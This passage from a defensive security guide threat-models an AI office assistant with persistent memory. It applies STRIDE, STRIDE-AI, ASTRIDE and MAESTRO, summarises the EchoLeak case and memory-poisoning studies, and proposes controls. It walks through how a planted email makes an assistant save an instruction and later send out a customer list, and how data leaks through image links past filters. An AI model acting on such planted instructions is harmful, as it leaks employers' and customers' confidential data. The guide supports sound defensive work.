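Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends logging prompts and context, attributing actions clearly and signalling when untrusted data influences an output. For the office assistant, each memory entry needs a link to the session, the employee's request and the emails and pages that were in the context window. Each tool call needs a list of the notes that the system had loaded. The log shows what was in the context window but not which sentence led to the action, so if the window held forty emails, an investigator would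 have to consider all forty. The log also duplicates confidential mail, so it needs its own protection.

### Information disclosure

Information disclosure is the easiest category to apply, since leaking the customer list is clearly a breach of confidentiality. But data can leak from the assistant in more ways than from the shop, and the assistant's tools can give it access to a lot of data that could leak.

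An assistant can disclose information from memory without an attacker being involved. Suppose the employee mentions a colleague's illness while asking for help with a rota, and the assistant saves it. A month later, the assistant drafts an email to a client and explains a delay by mentioning the illness, which the employee had a right to know about but the client did not. One defence is to label sensitive notes with a purpose or an audience, or to avoid saving them.

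The stranger steals the customer list through the database and mail connectors, and the company can block the theft at either one. The mail connector could block customer data from going to unapproved addresses. Restricting the database connector would be more effective, because if the monthly report needs only totals, the connector could return only totals and the stranger could not get the list this way.

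The developer's instructions can also leak. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) tested custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers configure for particular purposes. In each of seven categories, between 89 and 95 per cent of apps revealed their instructions. A company should assume that outsiders can read its assistant's instructions, so it should keep passwords and confidential rules out of them.

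### Denial of service

A single email might be enough to disable part of an assistant, whereas disabling a website usually takes a flood of traffic. The email could plant a note in the assistant's memory that company policy forbids customer reports, which could make the assistant refuse every request for one. The employee would see polite refusals instead of an error message and might not suspect an attack for weeks. An attacker could also fill memory with trivia until the useful notes no longer fit in the context window.

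When a denial-of-service attack works through tools, the damage is often financial. An email that tells the assistant to open 500 links costs the attacker almost nothing, but the company pays for every page the model reads. Huang and colleagues list this sort of excessive tool use as denial of service. The company can cap tool calls, spending and memory writes in each session. It should also let the employee start the assistant with memory switched off, to check quickly whether a saved note is causing the problem.

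### Elevation of privilege

Elevation of privilege normally means gaining permissions that nobody granted. Here the stranger gained none, because the assistant used its own legitimate access on his behalf. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, matches prompt injection to confused deputy attacks.

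*Who is the 'I' in AI?* defines the threat as an agent exceeding its delegated authority, for example by overspending a budget or running past its time limit. This definition works only if someone has written down the limits. The employee asked for a summary of her mail, and the assistant also saved a standing instruction. Unless the permission to summarise mail explicitly excludes writing to memory, it is hard to say what limit the assistant exceeded.

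The per-element procedure omits the elevation-of-privilege question for data stores. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* explains that a store only holds data and "operates at no privilege level". That is true of the shop's database, but the assistant can treat a note in its memory as an instruction and act on it using its access to mail and customer records. Persistent memory therefore needs the elevation question, as well as the repudiation question that the procedure otherwise reserves for logs. These two additions raise the total from 126 questions to 128.

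The tool threat does not require an outside attacker. The database connector logs in with an account that can read every customer's records, so an employee who is allowed to see only her own region could get the rest by asking the assistant. The connector should use the permissions of the employee it is serving, limited further to what the task needs.

The company could also require her to approve outgoing mail, provided she can see what she is approving. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline, two of the programs they tested, displayed every detail of a tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. In their demonstration attack, the stolen data was in the part that users couldn't see without scrolling.

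### The results for the office assistant

| Category | Threat to memory | Threat through a tool | Main defence | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger's note passes for the employee's preference | A fake mail connector receives messages | Software records sources and verifies publishers | Good for connectors, strained for text |
| Tampering | A stranger's email plants an instruction, or a backup restores a deleted one | A supplier changes a tool description after approval | Check writes, versions and descriptions | Good |
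| Repudiation | Nobody can tell who caused a note | The database log shows only the connector's account | Link each write and call to its request and sources | Needs a wider meaning |
| Information disclosure | A private note turns up in an email to a client | The assistant emails out the customer list | Return less data and restrict recipients | Good |
| Denial of service | A note makes the assistant refuse reports | An email sets off hundreds of page requests | Cap usage and allow a start without memory | Good, with cost added |
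| Elevation of privilege | A note acts with the assistant's access | An employee reads customers outside her region | Use the employee's own permissions, narrowed to the task | Strained, because no permission changes |

### Where to file prompt injection

The stranger's email fits three STRIDE categories. It is spoofing because it claims the auditors' authority, tampering because it changes what memory holds, and elevation of privilege because it lets the stranger use the employee's access. Published threat models also classify prompt injection differently. Huang and colleagues file it under tampering, and Zhang and colleagues derive their category for untrusted text in prompts and memory from tampering as well. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), an adaptation for AI systems, puts prompt injection under elevation of privilege. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds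 a seventh category for it.

Disagreements about how to categorise threats are older than language models. All Day DevOps' *How to Fail at Threat Modeling* says it doesn't matter which STRIDE letter covers a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts the messages between two parties, and that too much emphasis on the question can make a threat modelling programme fail before it starts. Shostack wrote in 2008 that determining threat types was almost certainly beyond non-experts and likely to cause strong disagreement between experts. His newer checklist for language models, *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), offers its items "as prompts, rather than categories", because someone may find a real threat and struggle to categorise it.

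Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again* argues instead that the purpose of STRIDE is to put each threat in the category that helps people understand how to mitigate it. Microsoft's teams had first used the letters as loose questions in meetings, but came to think this missed that purpose.

That argument is partly right about the stranger's email. If a team files the email only under spoofing, it will look for ways to verify senders, which won't help when the email comes from a real customer's hijacked account. Filing it only under elevation of privilege may lead the team to cut the assistant's permissions but leave the instruction in memory. It is better to record the threat once, list every category that applies and consider the defences for each.

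The choice of category matters more when people count threats. Huang and colleagues list 57, of which 22 are tampering, 16 information disclosure, 7 denial of service, 6 spoofing, 5 elevation of privilege and 1 repudiation. These totals depend on how they categorised each threat, so they don't show that tampering is the main danger or that repudiation hardly exists. For example, they put look-alike tool names under tampering but tools that masquerade as legitimate ones under spoofing. They also count remote code execution as tampering, although Kohnfelder and Garg treated it as elevation of privilege.

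A bigger problem with these totals is that Huang and colleagues took their threats from existing lists and then sorted them into the STRIDE categories. If those lists underrepresented repudiation threats, the totals would too. The per-element procedure starts from the categories instead, so it would have required checking every process in the diagram for repudiation threats.

To put each of their code-scanning rules in exactly one category, Zhang and colleagues went through five boundaries in a fixed order and assigned the rule to the first one with a matching missing guard. A team that wants consistent statistics could do the same after it has finished looking for threats, but it should not copy their choice of STRIDE categories. They left out denial of service, because a source-code scan cannot detect a system running out of resources, and repudiation, because they treated audit logs as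 a separate concern. Those omissions are reasonable for a code scanner, but the office assistant needs both categories.

### Threats that no letter covers

A threat that fits three letters will probably come up in the discussion. One that fits none may never come up.

The assistant might falsely tell the employee that a customer has cancelled a contract, even though nobody has impersonated anyone, altered data or gained access. Huang and colleagues file blind trust in a model's output under tampering and faulty output under denial of service, but neither classification is convincing. Singh and colleagues had similar trouble when they matched OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications to CWE, MITRE's list of software weaknesses. Misinformation was the only risk without a direct equivalent, which they attribute to its origin in how models generate text rather than in a software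 flaw.

Kohnfelder and Garg counted accidents as threats, so false output belongs in the threat model even if it fits none of the STRIDE categories. Memory makes false output more serious because if the assistant saves the supposed cancellation, the customer may be missing from next month's report too.

Gradual change is harder still. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents whose goals drift as biased material builds up in memory, with "no discrete payload or trigger". Suppose the office assistant reads one supplier's newsletters every week and saves what seems useful. After six months, its advice favours that supplier, though every note is accurate and would have passed a check when it was saved. *PerMIT* also notes that shared memory can contaminate other users without any attacker. Tampering is the closest category, but it leads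 people to look for a bad entry, and there may not be one. The team could instead give the assistant the same test requests every month, with and without its memory, and compare the answers.

Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* covers some of this. Its letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainable answers, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He means it only for the parts of a system that involve the language model, while STRIDE still applies to the whole system. A team that asked about hallucination and over-reliance would readily find the false cancellation.

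*PHANTOM-B* has no letter for persistent memory, so a team would have to consider memory poisoning under prompt injection. Shostack reports no test of whether teams find more threats with the list, and suggests that readers try it. Trying it on one component means asking eight extra questions, which takes perhaps an hour.

### Testing STRIDE on custom GPTs

Most of the threats above come from reasoning about a diagram. In *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also tried theirs on a live platform, OpenAI's custom GPTs, while the review *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) applies threat modelling to scenarios its authors devised. A developer can give a custom GPT instructions, files, links to a user's outside accounts, and the ability to browse the web and run code. The custom GPT analysis first appeared in *Opening A Pandora's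 Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) and describes the platform as it was in late 2023.

Tao and colleagues considered three combinations of attacker and victim:

- A malicious developer attacks an innocent user, for example by stealing data from a tax form that she uploads.
- A malicious user attacks an innocent developer's app, or attacks other users through it.
- A malicious developer and a malicious user both use the platform to share malware or other harmful material.

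They then looked for threats under each STRIDE category and reported 26 attack vectors. They validated 19 fully or partly and left the rest untested to avoid affecting the live system. Their summary names 15 types of attack, some of which work in more than one of the three combinations.

| Category | Types of attack | Number when counted by combination |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Disguised web addresses, fake websites | 3 |
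| Tampering | Altered content, attacks triggered by an event, altered shared files, changed file permissions | 6 |
| Repudiation | Stolen identity, actions that nobody can trace | 3 |
| Information disclosure | Phishing, collection of private data, exposure of the host machine's details | 7 |
| Denial of service | Floods of requests to a website, programs that multiply until the machine stops | 2 |
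| Elevation of privilege | Takeover of linked accounts, escape from the isolated machine that runs the code | 4 |

The last column adds up to 25, one fewer than the stated total. Either way, information disclosure and tampering account for about half of the attacks.

One of the tampering attacks closely resembles memory poisoning. An app calculated users' tax with a program stored among its files. Using only the chat window, a malicious user asked the app to change the program so that it subtracted 10,000 from the result. The change persisted after that conversation ended, and the next user received a wrong figure.

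The evidence on repudiation is weaker. Tao and colleagues had the same user request the identifier of the machine behind the app in two sessions, and the two values differed. They took this as a sign that the platform's logging might be weak. But OpenAI could have privately recorded which user had which machine, so an outside test cannot determine whether the logging is weak.

The study's attackers are all developers or users, so it leaves out the stranger, and that gap matters for the office assistant. None of the 15 types is indirect prompt injection, although these apps could browse the web. The closest is an attack in which a malicious user sets up websites that the app's searches will find, and the harm comes from other users visiting them.

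The six categories describe what can go wrong but not who might cause it, so a team should list possible attackers before it starts. For the office assistant, the list would include employees, the developer, the connector suppliers and anyone who can send an email, publish a web page or fill in a field in the customer database.

Tao and colleagues found at least two types of attack for each STRIDE category and confirmed most of their attack vectors in practice, so STRIDE is usable on this kind of system. Finding out how much it missed would require a second team to analyse the same platform using another method.

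### Redefining the categories: STRIDE-AI

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz kept the names of the six STRIDE categories but redefined each one. Spoofing means impersonating a model, for example through a website that offers free access to a well-known model and records what people type. Tampering means poisoning data or models, and repudiation means losing the records that would trace an output to its source. Information disclosure means model inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data by querying the model repeatedly. Denial of service means exhausting resources, and elevation of privilege means bypassing the model's safety training.

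These new meanings are useful, but the office assistant needs the old ones as well. If the team looked only for model inversion under information disclosure, it would miss the emailed customer list, which was never in the training data. The tampering example also concerns training data, so a team that relied on it could overlook the note in memory.

The threat modelling fits into an assessment with six phases:

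1. Define the scope.
2. Find the assets.
3. Model the threats with STRIDE-AI.
4. Assess the vulnerabilities.
5. Carry out penetration tests, in which testers attack the system.
6. Report the results, with repairs in order of priority.

In the third phase, the team maps the data flows and marks what Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz call "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries". It then applies the six redefined categories at each boundary, draws trees showing how an attacker could reach a goal, and chooses defences according to risk. A web tool guides the assessor and locks each phase until the previous one is complete.

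Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on one chatbot in an isolated test environment. The chatbot, which ran on the small model Llama-3-8b, answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each one three times because the model's answers vary. Two reviewers judged the 150 responses. An attack counted as a success if the chatbot went outside its assigned role, revealed its instructions or produced prohibited content.

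At first, 80 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails to separate them from instructions, and 15 per cent succeeded on the second test. For attacks hidden in retrieved documents, the kind closest to the stranger's email, success fell from 75 to 10 per cent. The figures must be rounded, since 30 runs of one kind cannot produce the 85 or 15 per cent reported for some kinds.

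The test shows that the two defences helped this chatbot against these attacks. It is much weaker evidence for STRIDE-AI, because plain STRIDE or OWASP's list could have led to the same defences, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did not compare the three. They also do not report rewriting the prompts to get past the new markers, as a determined attacker would. Markers of this kind gave much weaker protection in Dash and colleagues' tests of memory poisoning.

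The setting also differs from the office assistant's. The reviewers judged single responses, so the test could not show whether an instruction would survive in memory and take effect weeks later. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz name their reliance on one case as a main limitation and plan a study with several assessors. For now, STRIDE-AI is a reasonable source of extra questions, but the drop from 80 to 15 per cent does not reliably predict another team's results.

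### Adding a seventh category: ASTRIDE

Bandara and colleagues kept the six STRIDE categories and added a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers prompt injection, unsafe tool use, context or memory poisoning, and subversion of the model's reasoning. The advantage is that anyone who completes the checklist has to consider these attacks.

The drawback is that A stands for a type of system, while each of the other letters stands for the loss of a security property. Knowing that an attack threatens integrity suggests a check on memory writes, but no particular defence follows from knowing that it is specific to agents. Nearly everything in the office assistant's table could also go under A. A team that uses the seventh category should still record which of the original six properties each attack would violate.

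ASTRIDE is also a software platform that finds threats automatically. Several image-reading models each examine a diagram separately, and another language model combines their findings into one threat model. Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 diagrams with correct answers, all generated by software. They trained the image-reading models on five-sixths of the diagrams and kept the rest for testing.

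Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification", but they report no accuracy figure. They plot the models' error during training and note signs of overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. They also show what two models found in sample diagrams before and after training. One at first found only prompt injection, but after training it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use, and suggested defences.

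Those examples show that training taught the models to name more of the threats that Bandara and colleagues had put in the training data. They do not show how many real threats the platform misses, how many it invents, or whether the seventh category makes any difference. A fair test would give the same diagrams of real systems to several teams, some using six categories and some using seven, and count the confirmed threats each team found.

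## Tracing attacks that cross sessions or chain tools

STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE change the questions a team asks about each element of the diagram, but the team still examines the elements one at a time. It can therefore answer every question correctly and still miss an attack that depends on several elements together.

### Four components that each pass

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, the security architect Christian Schneider (2026) describes how a typical review of a company's assistant might go. The reviewers examine mail intake, document retrieval, the model and the tool connectors, and pass each one. The first two columns of this table follow his example, and the third turns his criticism of the review into questions.

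| Component | Why it passed | What the reviewers did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Mail intake | Mailbox access needs a login, and the mail system partly checks senders | What can the text of a message influence once it has arrived? |
| Retrieval | The software filters what it fetches and does not trust it | Which component will act on this text, and what else will be in the context window? |
| Model | Only authorised people can use it or see its instructions | Who else can write part of its input? |
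| Tool connectors | Each is on an approved list and checks permissions | Whose wish is behind this call? |

Each component passes review because of an assumption about a neighbouring component. Retrieval passes because the retrieval software never acts on the text it fetches, but the model does. The model passes because outsiders cannot log in to it, but retrieval puts their text in its input. The connectors pass because they take commands only from the model, but by then the model may be following an outsider's instructions.

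Schneider says the reviewers overlook three things: an attacker's text can survive and shape later decisions, one component's output can cause another's mistake, and a series of permitted actions can add up to a theft. He argues that this kind of attack "looks compliant" when a team applies STRIDE to each component, but not when it applies STRIDE to the whole attack path. In the office assistant, the path starts with a stranger's email and ends with the stranger having the customer list, which is clearly information disclosure.

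A good reviewer might ask the questions in the third column anyway, but nothing in the per-element procedure requires it.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. The security firm Aim Labs found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe its course:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business text. Microsoft's prompt-injection filter misses them.
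2. The employee later asks Copilot about her work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter that should remove outside links misses this one.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the address and the data in it to the attacker. A list of approved sites should block the request, but the attacker routes it through a Microsoft service on the list.

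The employee never has to open the email or click on anything, but she does have to use Copilot, as Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Their catalogue of 487 agent-related events lists EchoLeak as a demonstrated attack, not as actual harm, because nobody has documented a customer who lost data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

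In EchoLeak, the injection filter, the link filter and the list of approved sites each failed at their own job, so Schneider is only partly right to present it as an attack that breaks no individual component. Reddy and Gujral classify the failure of the approved-sites list as server-side request forgery, a familiar flaw in which a server fetches an address the attacker chooses. Reviewers could have found the gap in the link filter by testing it alone, but they would have had little reason to treat a missed link as urgent unless they also knew that a stranger could get the model to fill the link with confidential data.

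EchoLeak worked without persistent memory. Its malicious text stayed in the mailbox, so deleting the email would have removed it. An attack on the office assistant is harder to clean up because the instruction is also saved as a note.

### When the harm comes weeks later

When a system has persistent memory, an attack can get in long before it does damage. Schneider's conference talk *Every Component Passed Review* gives the example of a summary that an assistant writes for one user on Tuesday and reads back for another on Friday. The delay affects testing, permissions and investigation.

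A tester who sends the stranger's email and checks the assistant's reply will see a correct summary of an enquiry about prices. The test has to continue into later sessions, with requests that might cause the assistant to retrieve the note.

Permissions are a problem if several people share a memory. Suppose the office assistant kept one memory for a whole department. It could then follow a note planted through a trainee's inbox while using the finance director's access. The team therefore has to consider the permissions of the most privileged person whose sessions will load the note, rather than those of the person whose session created it.

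An investigation may begin long after the note was saved to memory. If the company deletes its logs after 14 days, the record of the stranger's email will be gone when the customer list leaks in the third week. The company may also have switched models in between, and the new model could follow a note that the old one would have ignored.

Different people can also carry out different steps of the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines a scenario in which one person plants a dormant instruction in shared memory or a popular add-on, and another later activates it with a routine email. Deleting that email leaves the instruction in place. Matsuoka found no real case, up to August 2026, of the full scenario, in which many agents destroy data and backups. Researchers have demonstrated the parts separately, but Matsuoka warns against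 treating those experiments as evidence that anyone has combined them.

OWASP's ten main risks for AI agents include memory poisoning as a separate entry, ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning), which covers the step where the stranger's instruction enters memory. A team that addresses only ASI06 has dealt with only that step, because the rest of the attack falls under other entries, such as goal hijack (ASI01) when the model obeys the email and tool misuse (ASI02) when it sends the list.

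OWASP has also matched the ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. For ASI06, the main requirements include filtering inputs, testing with attacks, separating customers' data and logging. Schneider notes that logging counts as a main defence because poisoning is invisible without it. But he found no specific requirement to label retrieved text with its source. A company might therefore pass certification without being able to tell the stranger's note from the employee's own.

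### How often memory poisoning works

Published success rates range from zero to almost 100 per cent. Much of the difference comes from which stage of the attack the researchers measured and what was already in memory.

The often-quoted high success rates for memory injection come from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Its attack, MINJA, got malicious records into memory 98.2 per cent of the time on average and led the agent to follow the attacker's chosen reasoning 76.8 per cent of the time. The attacker was an ordinary user who attached false explanations to questions, for instance that one patient's data was now under another patient's number. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and all users shared one memory. The office assistant's notes belong to a single employee, so the stranger could not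 use this route.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* repeated the medical version of MINJA on GPT-4o-mini. The attack worked 62 per cent of the time when memory was empty, but only 6.67 per cent when it held six genuine records, two of them about the same patient. On a small Llama model, success fell from 53 per cent to zero. The test used only one pair of patients and one question, and the number of runs is unclear because the percentages don't fit a single run of each of the 50 attack wordings. Still, the drop is large enough to cast doubt on any success rate measured with an empty memory.

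Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six models current in spring 2026 against an attack much closer to the stranger's email. The attacker controls a document, web page or email that the assistant reads, but cannot see the memory or take part in later conversations. When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 per cent of false notes about the user's preferences or beliefs, and 91.5 per cent of notes meant to cause an action later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2 and 6.5 per cent of the same two kinds of note.

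These high rates required an optimised attack text. A simpler attack text from earlier work got GPT-5.5 to save only 2.5 per cent of the action notes.

What happened next depended on whether the user's later request had anything to do with the note. These are the ranges across the six models for notes meant to cause an action:

| Measure | Later request related to the note | Later request unrelated |
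|---|---|---|
| The system retrieves a saved note | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| A retrieved note changes what the agent does | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| The whole attack succeeds, from document to action | 3–66% | 0–5% |

The range of 60 to 89 per cent in the paper's summary applies only after the note has been saved and retrieved. The bottom row of the table is a better guide to risk. The 3 per cent there must come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, since it saved so few of the notes. The "related" column applies to the office assistant, because the stranger's instruction concerns monthly customer reports and the employee later asks for one. Data theft was among the harder goals to plant, which lowers the stranger's chance of success.

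In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems using agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They added malicious text to one tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks in later sessions. When they tuned the attack text to each memory system, 30 to 71 per cent of runs had a successful attack in at least one later session.

The same experiment confirms that testers should continue past the first session. On Graphiti, one of the systems, the attack succeeded immediately in 4 per cent of runs but in a later session in 30 per cent.

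Yang and colleagues also tested the attack with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory. All five systems retrieved the malicious text less often than in comparable runs without those conversations. On Letta, another of the systems, the attack never worked in later sessions. On Memora, it affected only about 5 per cent of later tasks, but 45 per cent of runs included at least one success. The stranger would need only one success, because a single report contains the whole customer list.

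The malicious text could also spread within memory. When an agent acts on a planted instruction, the memory system may save a record of the action that repeats the instruction. Of the later A-MEM sessions that retrieved malicious text, 63 per cent retrieved at least one entry that the system had created or rewritten after the original attack. Someone who finds the original instruction should therefore search for copies before declaring the memory clean.

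*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memory moved their answers towards the attacker's target in 55 to 67 per cent of cases. Tool results and messages from other agents corrupted memory more often than the user's input did. For the office assistant, this is a reason to check text from its connectors first.

These percentages cannot be assumed to apply to another product. The office assistant's team would have to run its own test, with several months of ordinary notes in memory and a mix of related and unrelated requests. The team should count writes, retrievals and harmful actions separately, because the overall rate could be low either because a defence worked or because a note has not yet been retrieved.

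### Walking the path

Schneider's remedy is to follow an attack through the system from start to finish. He divides an agent into five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents) and traces how an attack moves from one to the next. A team that already has a detailed data-flow diagram can follow its arrows instead:

1. Choose an attacker and a goal. Schneider writes these in the form that product teams use for new features, stating who the person is, what he wants and why.
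2. Pick a point where the attacker's text can enter. Follow it to memory, from memory into a later session, and from there to the tool call that does the harm.
3. At each step, write down what has to be true for the attack to continue.
4. Find a control that would make that condition false.
5. Assume that the control fails, and see whether anything later on the path would still stop the attack.

For the office assistant, the goal might read: "As a stranger who knows the employee's email address, I want the assistant to send me the customer list every month, so that I can sell it to a competitor." The flow numbers below match those in the assistant's table of flows.

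| Step | Flows | Condition | Control that would break the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email enters the context window | 16, 4, 7 | The employee asks about her mail, and the connector returns the full text | Have a separate model without tools or memory summarise outside mail |
| The model asks to save the instruction | 9, 10 | The model obeys the email, and this session may write to memory | Block memory writes after the assistant has read outside mail |
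| The note stays in memory | 11 | Nobody notices or deletes it for three weeks | Show the employee each new note and let unconfirmed ones expire |
| The note returns | 12, 3, 7 | The system loads it with her other notes | Load only notes that she dictated or confirmed |
| The model fetches the customer list | 9, 15, 21, 20, 6 | The database account can read every customer, and the connector returns names | Return only totals for the monthly report |
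| The list leaves the company | 7, 9, 13, 17 | The assistant can write to any address | Send customer data only to approved addresses |

Most of these controls are deliberately ordinary software rules. A warning in the developer's instructions also has some effect, but an attacker can adapt to it. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to write such a warning, which cut the share of false preference notes saved by the model Kimi-K2.6 from 95 to 6 per cent. When they rewrote the attack knowing the warning, the share rose to 65 per cent.

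The summarising model in the first row is the least certain control in the table. It cannot save or send anything, but it could copy the stranger's instruction into its summary, and the main model might then follow that instruction.

Blocking memory writes would stop this attack, but not an email telling the assistant to send the customer list immediately. The rule about recipients would stop both. Data could still leave through web requests, much as it did through the image in EchoLeak, so the company also needs a similar restriction on those. Matsuoka calls a combination of controls that blocks every route a "cut set", and looks for cut sets in which every control is necessary.

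Returning only totals would be enough to block every attack path through the database. If the employee sometimes needs the names, the company has to rely on the two exit rules instead. The customer list might also be in her old mail, which is another path to the same goal and must be traced separately.

In its diagram, the team found three ways for outside text to reach memory and five things that saved text could lead to. That gives 15 paths, many of which share most of their steps. The team has already answered 128 STRIDE questions, so it can probably trace the worst paths in an afternoon.

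Schneider adds a quick check on every type of session, based on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. The team checks whether the assistant can read private data, take in text from untrusted sources and send anything out of the company. No session should combine all three. In the office assistant's session that leaks the list, the untrusted content is the stranger's text, stored as a saved note. A team could easily miss it because the employee opens no mail or web pages in that session. The team therefore has to count memory as untrusted whenever outside text could have reached it.

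### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) is a threat modelling framework for AI agents. Ken Huang introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an agent system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats. The last column applies them to the office assistant.

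| Layer | What it covers | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI model | The language model |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, vector stores and retrieval | Persistent memory and the customer database |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software used to build the agent | Context assembler and tool dispatcher |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines and cloud services it runs on | The company's servers |
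| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Records of memory writes and tool calls |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | Rules about recipients and data access |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and other agents it deals with | Mail, websites and the employee's software |

The team sorts the system's parts into layers and looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers. It then rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans defences and keeps monitoring. In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, an intruder uses a weakness in the servers (layer 4) to plant false data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The next training round builds that data into the model (layer 1).

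Looking across layers prompts the team to connect findings that it would otherwise list separately. It also prompts the team to consider questions that a data-flow diagram can leave out, such as whether an attacker could stop the monitoring system from detecting an attack.

MAESTRO is less help with the office assistant's flaw. Under data operations, Huang defines data poisoning as manipulating training data, so the nearest threats to the stranger's note are tampering with stored data and compromised retrieval. The layers also don't represent time. The note is in layer 2 when the assistant saves it and is still there three weeks later, so the gap between sessions doesn't show up as a crossing between layers. Huang tells teams to analyse how the layers interact but doesn't set out a walk through the attack with a condition at each step, so a team using MAESTRO would still need to do one.

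### Does MAESTRO find more than STRIDE?

Many writers on agents say STRIDE is not enough. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, states as established that STRIDE and similar frameworks cannot follow threats through memory, planning and tools. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point that needs major additions for agents. These are reasonable opinions rather than measured results.

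*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes adding MAESTRO to TITO, a program that scans source code for threats and had previously relied on a version of STRIDE. Leath and Huang ran TITO on an agent that could execute commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found nine threats and linked some of them into a chain in which a user's message could influence the model, which could then run commands with the application's full privileges. The agent's long-term memory could preserve the attack for later conversations.

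That is a useful result that readers could easily have missed in a list of separate flaws. But Leath and Huang don't report a scan of the same code with MAESTRO switched off. The command they ran also had a separate option for attack paths, which may have contributed more to finding the chain than the seven layers did. They also use the layers inconsistently with the original framework, putting the agent's tools in layer 4, which Huang had reserved for infrastructure. Both are assessing their own tool, and Huang is also assessing his own framework.

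In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that MAESTRO can produce a thorough threat model. They used it on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, and listed 48 threats. They rated eight as high risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol and built working demonstrations that covered all eight. The protocol's signatures protect a payment order after signing, but an attacker can manipulate what the agent reads beforehand and so obtain a valid signature on a purchase the user did not intend.

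Their evaluation includes a comparison with STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to draft STRIDE threat models. This comparison can reveal gaps in a catalogue, but it cannot show which framework is better, because the researchers also studied the protocol's phases and five ways of deploying it, and that work would have improved a STRIDE analysis too. A fair trial would give two equally skilled teams the same diagram and number of hours, and ask both to trace attack paths.

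STRIDE's defenders can reasonably reply to its critics that it was never meant to rule out scenarios or attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg were already writing about break-ins that lead to further break-ins. The security firm Bishop Fox describes STRIDE and MAESTRO as complementary, and Schneider says that his method adds to traditional threat modelling and that STRIDE still works for individual components.

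The quality of the diagram also matters a lot. Schneider's imaginary reviewers looked at four components, and memory was not one of them. The office assistant's diagram has an arrow into persistent memory, so the team asks about tampering there. The standard per-element procedure covers elevation of privilege only for processes, but the team added that question for persistent memory. Either question could lead the team to the planted note. By asking other questions, the team would find that the database account can read every customer's records and that the mail connector can write to anyone.

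But these would be three separate entries in a list of well over a hundred, and the team might judge each one tolerable. The note seems minor if nobody considers what it could trigger, and the broad database account seems acceptable because only the assistant uses it. The team sees how serious they are together only when it traces the attack path. It makes sense to apply STRIDE first to a diagram that includes memory, then trace the paths to the worst outcomes, and use MAESTRO's layers at the end, as Schneider does, to check for parts of the system that nobody has examined.

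## Deciding whether a finding can be given a CVSS score

The team now has a list of threats and several traced attack paths, but it cannot score most of them yet. Given only the threat "someone could tamper with the assistant's memory", an analyst would have to guess how the attacker gets in and what the attack damages before choosing values for the eleven base metrics. The team first has to identify the flaw that makes the threat possible.

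### From a threat to a vulnerability

A finding is ready to score when the team can name four things:

- the flaw, meaning what the system does that it should not
- the product that contains the flaw
- the security boundary that an attacker crosses, meaning a rule about who may see or do something
- the party who can fix the flaw

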